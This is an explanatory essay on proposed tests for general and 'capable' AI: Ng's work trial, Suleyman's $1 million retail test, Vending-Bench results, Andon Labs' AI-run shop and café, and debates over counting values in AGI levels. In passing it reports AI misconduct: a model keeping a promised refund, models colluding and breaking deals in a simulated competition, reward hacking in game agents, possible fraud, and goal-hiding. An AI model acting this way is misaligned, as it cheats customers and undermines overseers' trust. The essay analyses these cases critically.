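Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, proposed the pass-or-fail Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely, and gives the AI a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. For example, the AI might train as a call centre operator, then take real calls and receive regular feedback. It passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

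The judge keeps the job secret until the test begins, so developers cannot train a model for it. Ng thinks this secrecy also makes the test better at measuring generality than a fixed benchmark. He wants his test to replace the original Turing test because competitors in the Loebner Prize, which staged the original, found that imitating human typing errors helped fool judges. He also hopes his test will discourage companies from announcing AGI based on a much lower standard.

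However, one job cannot show that a system is general. Ng says AGI can reasonably be defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but an AI can pass his test by completing a single task. One judge might pass a system on bookkeeping that another would fail on teaching. Many judges could set different jobs, but Ng doesn't say how many of those jobs an AI would need to pass. The test also has no levels below a pass and leaves out physical work.

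This test does handle memory better than an average of ten scores. An assistant that forgot Monday's training would probably fail on Tuesday, even if it was very good at mathematics. If it kept useful notes on the computer, it could pass, and the judge would not have to decide whether the notes counted as memory.

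## What is artificial capable intelligence, and has any system passed its test?

Artificial capable intelligence (ACI) is AI that can achieve complex goals in the world with little human oversight. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who later became head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "modern Turing test" to recognise it. An AI passes if it turns $100,000 into $1 million through online retail. Like Ng's work trial, the test gives an AI a job to do, but it measures the result in money. No documented system has passed.

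### Between chatbots and AGI

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Suleyman (2023) argued that language models had almost passed the original Turing test, and arguably already had, but that this told people little about what the models could achieve or how they would affect society. A chatbot might discuss a business plan convincingly but be unable to carry it out. Suleyman wrote that his own test was about what a machine can do, not whether it was "intelligent as such".

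He also thought the public debate focused on the AI already in people's phones and on AGI and superintelligence, which might arrive at some unknown date. It overlooked the systems that would come in between and could change the economy without matching people at everything. In *The Coming Wave*, the book that introduced ACI, Bhaskar and Suleyman expected such systems within two to five years. Their examples of what ACI would do range from organising a retirement party to running a hospital or planning an invasion. Suleyman argues that most business now passes through screens, so an AI that can use a computer as an office worker does could take over a large part of it, with a small team of managers checking its work.

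ACI is therefore the second of three stages, between existing AI and AGI. It has no levels of its own, and an AI either passes the test or fails.

In the essay's version of the test, the AI is told to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The book names Amazon as the platform. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and delivery companies, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. Writing a strategy and some advertising copy, which GPT-4 could already do, would not be enough. Fortune (2023) adds that the product idea should be original.

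Suleyman thought this would take better "hierarchical planning", which means breaking a goal into smaller goals and fitting the results together. An agent that orders 5,000 lamps, for example, has to book storage before they arrive and start advertising early enough to sell them. The AI would also need a reliable memory and up-to-date information about components and shipping. He allowed a person to approve the AI's decisions at various points, open a bank account and sign documents, but the AI had to do the rest.

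Suleyman's forecasts for when this would happen differ. His July 2023 essay suggests it could be as little as two years away. His book, in a passage that *Book review* quotes, predicts that AI would succeed with a few minor human interventions within a year, and with full autonomy within three to five years. At Davos in January 2024, he said AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. The one-year forecast seems to have been wrong, but the longer ones do not expire until 2028 or 2029.

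Suleyman also wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone deployed such a system in the real world. This is hard to reconcile with his test, because an AI can pass it only by trading with real customers and suppliers.

### Is money a good measure?

Some critics disliked using wealth as a sign of intelligence. Gizmodo mocked the test as judging an AI by whether it can get rich quick, and Hackaday remarked that by this measure most of us aren't intelligent either. Suleyman can answer that he deliberately set intelligence aside, but Hackaday's point still raises a problem for his sequence of stages. Legg's definition requires AGI to do only the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and people can't typically turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. A system could therefore be AGI and still fail the test for the stage before it.

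Hackaday also suggested that a simple script for picking mutual funds could make the million given enough time. At an annual return of 7%, this would take 34 years, so the time limit rules out this approach. The limit also makes the test very demanding for a real business, which would have to grow by 47% a month to multiply its money by ten in six months.

The requirement to "make $1 million" is unclear because it could refer to sales, profit or the final balance. Suppose an agent spends all its money on stock every month and, after all its costs, gets back 20% more than it spent. Its total sales would pass $1 million in the sixth month, when it would have about $299,000 in the bank. Its balance would reach $1 million in the thirteenth month, and its profit would reach that amount in the fourteenth. After six months, an examiner who counted sales could pass this agent, while one who looked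 at the balance would fail it.

**Capital.** A budget of $100,000 lets an agent survive early mistakes that would ruin most people starting a business. The sum may also leave out some costs, such as the model's computing power and engineers' time building and repairing the software around it. If an agent makes $900,000 but its developer spends $2 million getting it to work, it passes the test without being productive. The developer's name could be worth money too, since customers might buy a lamp because an AI designed it.

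**Luck.** Suppose that one new product in 1,000 becomes a craze and turns $100,000 into $1 million, whatever the seller does, and that the other 999 lose everything. If 1,000 people each give an unskilled agent $100,000, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

or 63%. With one success, the 1,000 owners would have lost $99 million between them, but newspapers would probably report on the agent that made a million.

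How strongly a success indicates skill depends on how many attempts were made. Suppose a skilled agent has a 30% chance of success. If a company announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, that result is 300 times more likely with a skilled agent than with one of these unskilled agents. If 1,000 people try and the public learns only that somebody succeeded, that result is practically certain with skilled agents and 63% likely with unskilled ones, a ratio of about 1.6.

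Repeating the test would make it much harder to pass by luck. An unskilled agent that made ten attempts would have about a one in 8 million chance of succeeding at least three times. However, ten attempts would need $1 million of capital. They would also have to involve different products or periods, because a single craze could make all ten succeed.

The result could depend on market conditions, since an agent might pass during a boom and fail a year later without getting any worse. The test could also become harder as AI improves, because thousands of sellers using the same model might find the same promising products and undercut one another. Comparing the agent with human sellers who start with the same amount of money in the same month would address both problems, but the test would lose the simplicity that Suleyman wanted.

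An agent could commit fraud by taking orders for goods it doesn't have, and could hold $1 million before customers start asking for refunds. The 2023 instruction does not forbid this. An examiner would have to wait for returns, complaints and unpaid bills before counting the money, and would still have to decide whether to count profit from harmful but legal conduct.

Suleyman's test allows a human to "approve various points", which could cover very different amounts of human help. If an agent proposes 20 products and its supervisor approves only the one that goes on to sell, the supervisor may have made the most valuable decision in the business. To show how much the supervisor contributed, the developer could publish every proposal, refusal and correction. It could also have the same supervisor work with a much weaker model and measure how much the profit falls.

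Other tests based on money or employment have different weaknesses. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" favoured by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. An employer who has seen the work is less likely to mistake luck for skill, but the test covers only one job, as Ng's does. Leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, 100,000 times Suleyman's target. A company with thousands of employees would earn those profits, so they would be even weaker evidence of what its models can do without help.

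### A simulated vending machine

The most systematic evidence about AI and business comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. An agent runs a vending machine business and is scored on the money it makes. In the original version, the agent could search for products and order them itself, but it had to delegate physical jobs, such as filling the machine, to a second agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, according to The Decoder. Results varied widely between runs. Even the best models sometimes had bizarre "meltdowns", and some models sold nothing in their worst runs.

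Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee for the machine. Andon Labs made this version more like real business by adding suppliers who try to cheat the agent, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A run takes about 2,000 turns, while the other benchmarks Andon Labs listed in a talk at AI Engineer (2026) take 175 or fewer. Vending-Bench 2 therefore tests whether an agent can keep to a plan over a long period, one of the abilities Suleyman thought ACI would need.

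| Agent | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5, against competitors | $11,182 | 22 |
| Strong human strategy (Andon Labs' estimate) | $63,000 | 126 |

Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first in Zhipu's February 2026 paper on GLM-5. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The figure for Opus 5 is not directly comparable with the other scores. It comes from a different test in August 2026, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), in which Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and the models could email one another. Models released since then may do better.

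On paper, Gemini 3 Pro has already increased its money by more than the factor of ten that Suleyman asked for. But it took a year, and $500 is much easier to multiply than $100,000 because one machine can serve only a limited number of customers. An agent starting with $100,000 would have to run about 200 machines.

*AutoVend* (2026) tests whether agents can manage this kind of expansion. Its agents run a network of machines from a shared warehouse and pay for each restocking visit. Stock in the warehouse earns nothing, so they have to decide which machines are worth a visit. Four of the five language model agents did worse than a fixed set of rules for controlling stock. Suleyman's test lacks this useful comparison, which shows whether an agent's judgement adds anything to what ordinary software can do. *AutoVend* also describes two recent benchmarks for online selling, MerchantBench and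 E-Commerce Bench, which are closer to the business Suleyman had in mind. E-Commerce Bench includes several shops that share their stock and have to wait for payment.

The comparison between models and people is less certain than the $63,000 figure suggests, because that figure is an estimate of what a strong strategy could earn. Epoch AI takes it to mean that even the top models make only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. By that measure, Gemini 3 Pro reaches 9% of human performance and Opus 5 reaches 18%. However, the only human result from the original Vending-Bench was below Claude's average, so an ordinary person might also do worse than the models in Vending-Bench 2.

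Newer models don't always make more money. In results from Andon Labs' talk, Claude Opus 4.7 finished first, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with Claude Fable 5 behind them. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 but was also more aligned than earlier Claude models. It may have made less because it refused to do things that Opus 4.6 had done, such as promising a customer a refund and then keeping the money. But it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench, another Andon Labs test, so lower ability could be part of the explanation, and the final balance alone is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

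### Shops with real customers

People started giving AI real money before Suleyman published his test. Information Age mentions HustleGPT, an early 2023 experiment that gave GPT-4 $100 to build a business. GPT-4 could only give advice, which a person had to carry out, so the experiment fell far short of what Suleyman meant by ACI.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could work continuously for days or weeks without human intervention, because this limits how useful it can be to the economy. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15, sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts.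 The shop lost money in this first phase. Later versions had newer models and better tools, but Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one into giving away its entire stock.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. Together they had made more than $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 each, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The profit must have been lower. The AI agents made the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to do physical work. The customers were unusually interested in AI, which probably helped sales but also meant that many knew how to trick a chatbot.

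For its next experiment, in April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. It gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 to run the shop, coincidentally the same starting amount as in Suleyman's test. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna could decide on the stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, and chose the two people who would work there.

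Five months later, Luna had about $60,000 left. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found a random selection of games, books and soap dispensers, but no other customers. Sales were far below the cost of the tokens Luna used. If the shop went on losing $8,000 a month, its money would run out in less than eight months, long before the lease ended. The losses might shrink, because some of the early spending would have gone on opening the shop.

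Accounts differ on how much people help Luna. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), while the SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve every decision. Both could be true if the approvals are a formality, but the staff also seem to use their own judgement. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he were running the shop alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that was actually an electrical cover. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

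The shop's first dismissal shows this mixture. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. After repeated warnings, Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Suleyman's rules would allow the human approval. The forgotten policy is a more serious problem because he listed reliable memory as a requirement for ACI.

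Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, which protects them from a bad decision by Luna but also gives the business support that an independent shop would lack. Customers' curiosity about the AI is another hidden advantage. *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice less than two weeks after the opening, acknowledges that some customers came because of the AI and that this would not last three years.

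**Mona.** Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month and put Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona started well. It read the lease, listed urgent jobs such as registering the business, advertised for baristas and hired two. It also sold 300 coffees in advance for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts revenue for the first 14 days at more than $4,000. If that includes both deals, they brought in almost a third of it.

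Mona was much worse at stocking a kitchen. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Someone who has worked in a kitchen would have easily avoided these mistakes.

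UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* reports that the café started with more than $21,000 and spent much of it on setting up. By early May it had less than $5,000 left, after sales of more than $5,700, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). It was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $10 a sale, fewer than ten sales would bring in less than $100 a day, compared with about $290 a day in the first fortnight. Cheaper models would reduce the token bill, but the café would still need more customers.

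### Does anything meet the original terms?

| | Suleyman's test | Claude Opus 5 | Luna | Mona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Online retail | Simulated vending | Shop | Café |
| Starting money | $100,000 | $500 (simulated) | $100,000 | More than $21,000 |
| Time | A few months | A simulated year | Five months | About three weeks |
| Money at the end | $1 million | $11,182 (simulated) | About $60,000 | Less than $5,000 |
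| Human role | Approvals, bank account, signatures | Not needed for the business | Serving customers, approvals | Making and serving coffee |

None of these cases meets the test's terms. Luna started with the required amount of money, but it runs a physical shop and has lost money. Opus 5 made a profit, but only in a simulation, and the profit was far too small.

The failures of Luna and Mona are only weak evidence that an AI could not pass. Shops and cafés have to pay rent and wages, and much of the work depends on seeing what is on the shelves. An online seller can avoid most of this by having another company store and deliver its goods. Nobody seems to have published a controlled attempt at the task Suleyman set, with $100,000, an online platform and a full record of human help. A private attempt may have succeeded without being reported, because a seller with a profitable agent has good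 reason to keep its methods from competitors.

Many more attempts are likely. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent designed to run any company, with access to email, banking, a phone and a web browser. Andon Labs hopes other people will use Pion to run far more experiments than it could run alone. If thousands of people do, one of them may well report a spectacular profit. The number of businesses that failed will matter as much as that profit, and Andon Labs would be well placed to publish both figures.

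### Humanist superintelligence

In November 2025, Suleyman announced that Microsoft would work towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that goes far beyond human ability in ways that help people and always remains under their control. He preferred systems designed for particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or finding sources of clean energy, to an all-purpose system with a high degree of autonomy. He did not set a pass mark for this aim like the $1 million in his test for artificial capable intelligence.

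The new aim is compatible with ACI but has a different standard for success. A medical system that made better diagnoses than any doctor would meet Suleyman's 2025 standard even if it could not sell products. An agent that passed his 2023 test might have the broad independence he now wants to limit. Much depends on the human approvals he allowed in the test. The agent can be both capable and under control if a supervisor can understand and refuse its important decisions. If the supervisor approves everything because there is too much to read, the agent might still pass the test but would be a poor model for humanist superintelligence.

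*Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported on 6 January that Suleyman had called ACI, in a post on X, the next big milestone he was watching for on the way to AGI. Telecomlive reproduces the post's new wording of the test, in which an agent has to take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1M". This rules out the most obvious kinds of fraud and suggests that the final balance is what counts. The post leaves out the online shop, the time limit and the list of permitted human steps, perhaps only to save space. Taken literally, it would let an agent pass by putting the money in a mutual fund and waiting 34 years. Suleyman was still describing ACI as a future milestone six months after the earliest date he had suggested for it in his essay.

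## Should good values count towards an AGI level?

The designers of AGI levels disagree about whether conduct should count. BIGAI grades values alongside abilities, while DeepMind's ladder, the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhipu's stages leave values out. Morris and colleagues saw a danger in the original version of Suleyman's test, because a test that rewards only profit gives an agent no reason to care about anything else. The word "legally" in the newer version makes the agent's conduct part of the test.

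Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "having values", which can mean at least three things:

- **Having some values:** the agent prefers some outcomes to others and acts on its preferences, whatever they are.
- **Understanding human values:** the agent can tell what people will want, resent or think wrong.
- **Acting on good values:** the agent treats people well, even when nobody has told it to.

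A con artist has strong preferences and may understand his victims' hopes better than their friends do, but he doesn't act on good values. A robot that explores a building out of curiosity has preferences of a sort and may understand nothing about people. An argument for counting preferences, understanding of people or good values towards a level may therefore not support counting the other two.

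### The case for counting them

BIGAI's main argument is that an agent needs values to choose its own tasks. The reasoning of Peng and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. A general agent must be able to choose tasks that nobody has given it.
2. To choose a task, an agent must prefer one state of the world to another.
3. An agent without values has no such preferences.
4. An agent without values is therefore not general.

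Someone could reject the first premise, since an assistant that waits for instructions but can then do anything a person can do seems general enough for most purposes. DeepMind's researchers partly accept the premise, though. Burnell and colleagues list setting and maintaining goals among the abilities a general system should have, but they don't ask whether the goals are good.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that a general agent needs some values. A machine whose goal is to fill the house with paper clips will also set itself one task after another. Peng and colleagues support their case with research on agents that learn skills out of curiosity, and curiosity is not a moral value. Their conclusion that the values must be good depends on their premise that AGI exists to serve human society. As with embodiment, this makes good values a requirement for usefulness rather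 than generality.

BIGAI can reply that the two are hard to separate in practice. An agent that sweeps up a hundred-dollar bill with the rubbish, or hands sharp scissors to a toddler, seems to lack common sense as much as good values. It can't know what to do in a home without knowing what matters to the people who live there. This is a good argument for counting an understanding of human values towards an AGI level, but it does not cover an agent that knows the scissors are dangerous and hands them over anyway.

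Zhu expects good conduct to develop too. In his ICLR talk, he proposed to discuss how morality and social norms emerge from BIGAI's framework, and called this a solution to AGI safety. If he is right, agents that rise through the framework's ability levels should also rise through its value levels. BIGAI can test this prediction only if it grades ability and values separately.

A second argument is that AGI should match human abilities, which include social and moral understanding. DeepMind's researchers largely agree. Burnell and colleagues would test social cognition, which covers reading tone of voice and body language, working out what other people believe and want, following social norms, cooperating and negotiating. Morris and colleagues want an AGI benchmark to test whether a system can model its users accurately and asks for help when appropriate, partly because they consider both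 necessary for alignment.

But the same list of social skills includes deception and persuasion, with a note that each could be harmful in some contexts. So a system would get more credit for being able to lie skilfully. The argument from human abilities supports giving credit for understanding people, whatever the system uses that understanding for.

Research on "moral competence" makes the boundary less clear. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes it from moral performance, which means only producing morally appropriate answers. A competent model produces them because of morally relevant considerations. If one model recommends giving a donated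 liver to the sicker of two patients because that patient's need is more urgent, and another does so because that patient's name came first, they perform equally well but only the first shows competence.

If moral competence is an ability, a scheme that ranks abilities has a reason to include it. Competence in this sense shows that a system can act well for good reasons, but the system may still act badly when it has something to gain, just as a driver who can keep to the speed limit may still break it every day.

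The third argument is about trust. Peng and colleagues say people need to trust an AGI's ability to do a job correctly and, "more importantly", its values, so that they can rely on it to follow society's rules and morals. If people use levels to decide what to let a system do, a level that ignores its conduct leaves out something they need to know. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the *Nature* paper's authors works, says the researchers regard moral competence as key evidence that a system is safe to use for decisions such as who should receive an organ transplant.

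Of the three arguments, only this one directly supports counting good conduct. It is stronger if people tend to assume that a high-ranking system is also good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morals. People who assume this will find a high level on DeepMind's ladder more reassuring than they should. Still, the argument shows only that people need information about values. They could get it without a combined score, just as car buyers check both top speed and crash rating without averaging them.

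### Does intelligence bring good values with it?

The best-known reason to treat values and intelligence separately is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

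The "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and doesn't imply that they are all equally likely or that developers could easily give a system the goals they intend. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both in theory and in the physical world.

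If the thesis is true, good values are neither a part nor a sign of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. A scheme that treated them as either would have to rate a brilliant planner with terrible aims as unintelligent, and Bostrom warned against overlooking very powerful systems that fail moral standards. But if nobody can infer an agent's values from its abilities, examiners have all the more reason to test those values, and BIGAI could use this point in its defence.

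Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give supporters of inclusion a better reply. They accept the orthogonality thesis for "instrumental" intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal, but doubt that it holds for general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about paper clips could decide that this is a poor way to spend a life. A system that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking should be able to do the same. AGI levels are supposed to measure general intelligence, so on this view a system that can't question its own aims lacks an ability that people have.

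Dung answers in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an agent can be able to reflect on a goal without having a motive to change it. An agent that wanted only paper clips could write an excellent ethics paper and conclude that morality forbids what it is doing. It would usually still have no reason to stop, because adopting a new goal would mean fewer paper clips. People change their goals, but Dung points out that they don't revise basic drives such as the need for oxygen, and an AI's final goal might be more like a drive.

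Dung also draws on how developers train current systems. In reinforcement learning, they can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward they choose. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing as intended. They became more skilful without getting any closer to what their developers wanted.

The dispute then depends partly on how AI learns. Dung describes the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice other important features of the world may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If the two are also connected in machines, highly able systems with bad values would be possible but uncommon. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of difficult real-world tasks from almost any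 reward. If only some rewards work, high ability would put limits on a system's goals, though not necessarily moral ones.

Some philosophers hope that moral truth will lead highly intelligent AIs to have good values. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives three conditions for this: objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, but only 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it.

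Even if internalism is true, it might not rule out dangerous machines. Dung argues that a strict internalist would say that a machine which calls killing wrong and then kills everyone never made a sincere moral judgement. This may be the right way to describe the machine, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

An environment can make some combinations of intelligence and goals hard to sustain. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any combination is possible in every environment, from a weak version, in which almost any combination is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version. For instance, a harmful robot might not achieve much for long in a home whose owners switch off any robot that harms them. It might also learn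 to hide its goals, so the absence of visible harm would be weak evidence of good values.

### Ranking what a system can do

Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to focus on "capabilities, not processes". They use this principle mainly to exclude consciousness and human-like thinking, which are hard to test and might not affect what a system can accomplish. The principle doesn't exclude values by itself, because anyone can observe whether an agent steals. Burnell and colleagues' distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do gives a stronger reason to exclude values.

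A developer can change a model's behaviour with new instructions or a little more training, and someone else may be able to undo the change. If conduct counted towards the level, a model could drop from level 4 to level 1 in a day without losing any of its skills. Anyone who wants to know what a stolen copy could do needs a level based only on skills.

Supporters of inclusion can reply that an agent's values can affect even a ranking of capability. Claude Opus 4.8's low earnings in the vending simulation suggest that a test rewarding results can rank an honest agent below a dishonest one of equal skill. To avoid this, an examiner would have to find out how well each agent could do if it were willing to cheat.

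Morris and colleagues at DeepMind lean towards testing dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or doing advanced biochemistry, because most of them also have good uses. They would run the tests in isolated environments, and they admit that a public benchmark could help malicious people train systems for these skills. A system would then reach a higher level partly because it could do more harm, which makes sense if levels are meant as warnings rather than recommendations.

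### Two equally able agents

Suppose two household agents look after elderly people. Both can cook, manage medicines and pay bills, and both reach level 4 in all five of the Tong Test's ability dimensions. The helpful agent protects its owner's interests, while the harmful agent uses its skills to talk its owner into signing over the house. An examiner who knows this gives the helpful agent 4 for values and the harmful agent 1. The table adds a less able but well-behaved agent and a toy robot that can do very little.

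| Agent | Each of five abilities | Values | Lowest score | Average of six | Abilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful agent | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Less able agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Toy robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the three ways to set a single level is satisfactory. If the lowest score decides, the harmful agent gets the same level as the toy robot, although only the harmful agent could take somebody's house. If the average decides, the harmful agent ranks above the less able agent, which would be much safer to have at home. If only abilities count, the harmful agent gets the same level as the helpful one.

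A different formula wouldn't solve the problem. Any level that combines ability and values goes up when either improves, but the danger from a badly motivated agent goes up with its ability and down as its values improve. A single number can't show whether an agent is harmless because it is good or because it is weak. A vector can, because it keeps the scores separate. The harmful agent's six scores are 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, so a reader can see both what it is able to do and why it shouldn't have access to a bank account.

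BIGAI presents its levels as milestones on the way to AGI and compares agents with children of particular ages, which encourages people to read a low level as a lack of power. This weakens BIGAI's possible defence that the single low level works like a licence. A failed driving test doesn't prove that the driver couldn't hurt anyone, and level 1 could likewise mean "not ready for use" if everyone read the levels that way.

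The damage from a misleadingly low level would depend on who relies on it. The leading American developers would probably not relax their precautions because of one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that their safety frameworks require extra protection when a model has specific dangerous capabilities, regardless of its general intelligence. It adds that such capabilities may arrive before AGI by any definition. A buyer or legislator who sees only "level 1" would not have these frameworks to fall back on.

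### Whose values?

A grade for good values also needs a standard for which values are good. BIGAI's top value level concerns the values of a group, and Peng and colleagues want an AGI to follow the values of human society rather than those of particular people or organisations. But people disagree about values, both between societies and within them.

Suppose a family asks a care robot not to tell their grandmother that she has cancer. Some people would consider silence kind and respectful of the family, while others would say that the grandmother has a right to know. Either choice could reflect a group's values, so two examiners could give the same robot opposite grades. A group can also have bad values. A robot that reports its owner's private opinions to an oppressive government might be serving the group as its leaders understand it, but it would be perverse to rank it above a robot that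 protects its owner. Haas and colleagues regard moral pluralism, the existence of different reasonable moral views, as a challenge that requires a new standard for AI used around the world.

BIGAI's best answer is that people agree about much of this. Hardly anyone thinks a robot should let a toddler play with sharp scissors, and an examiner can test such cases without settling the harder ones. Tests of ability also depend on their designers' choices, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to include art history. But a dispute about group values can turn a top grade into a fail, whereas one about art history changes a system's score by only a point or two. This is a reason to report grades for values separately and to name the standard used.

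### A separate scale for trust

Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed a middle course, which keeps safety out of the capability score but expects the two to rise together. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. If both improve at the same rate, a developer's models move along a line at 45 degrees. Yang and colleagues think safety has lagged so far behind capability that progress is well below that line, and they call the result "crippled AI". Zhou Bowen, one of the paper's four authors, also helped to develop the idea of specialised generalists.

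The "law" is a guiding principle, not a measured regularity, and it allows some deviation from the line. The region of high capability and low safety, where the harmful household agent belongs, contains the "red lines", which Yang and colleagues take from an international group of scientists. These lines cover AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps people develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives. A "yellow line" gives an early warning. Models with capabilities below it need only basic testing, while those above it need much stricter safeguards.

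The paper sorts technical methods for making AI safer into three layers, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The ladder rises from noticing associations, to predicting the effects of an intervention, to imagining what would have happened otherwise.

- **Approximate alignment** fits a model to human values by training it on examples of good answers, or by removing the influence of harmful data.
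- **The intervenable layer** lets people or other models inspect and correct a system, for instance through feedback on its answers or studies of its internal workings.
- **The reflectable layer** has the system examine its own decisions and consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Yang and colleagues then define five levels of trustworthy AGI, each building on the one before. The examples in the last column are new and concern an agent that runs a hospital pharmacy.

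| Level | What people can trust | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | It gathers and interprets information accurately | It reads prescriptions correctly |
| 2. Reasoning | Its steps are clear, checkable and consistent with ethical standards | It shows why two drugs are unsafe together |
| 3. Decision-making | Its actions fit human values, and people can intervene | It holds back a doubtful dose and explains why |
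| 4. Autonomy | It keeps to its principles while it adapts and improves itself | It finds faster methods without skipping checks |
| 5. Collaboration | It deals openly and reliably with people and other AI systems | It agrees with other hospitals on how to share a scarce drug |

On this scale, the harmful agent would have a high capability score and a low trust level, so the low level would not make it look weak. But the two scales are not fully independent. Reading a prescription correctly is an ability, and an agent that does it well could reach the first trust level even if its aims were terrible. The trust scale also ranks how much people can trust a system to do, which depends on its skill as well as its values.

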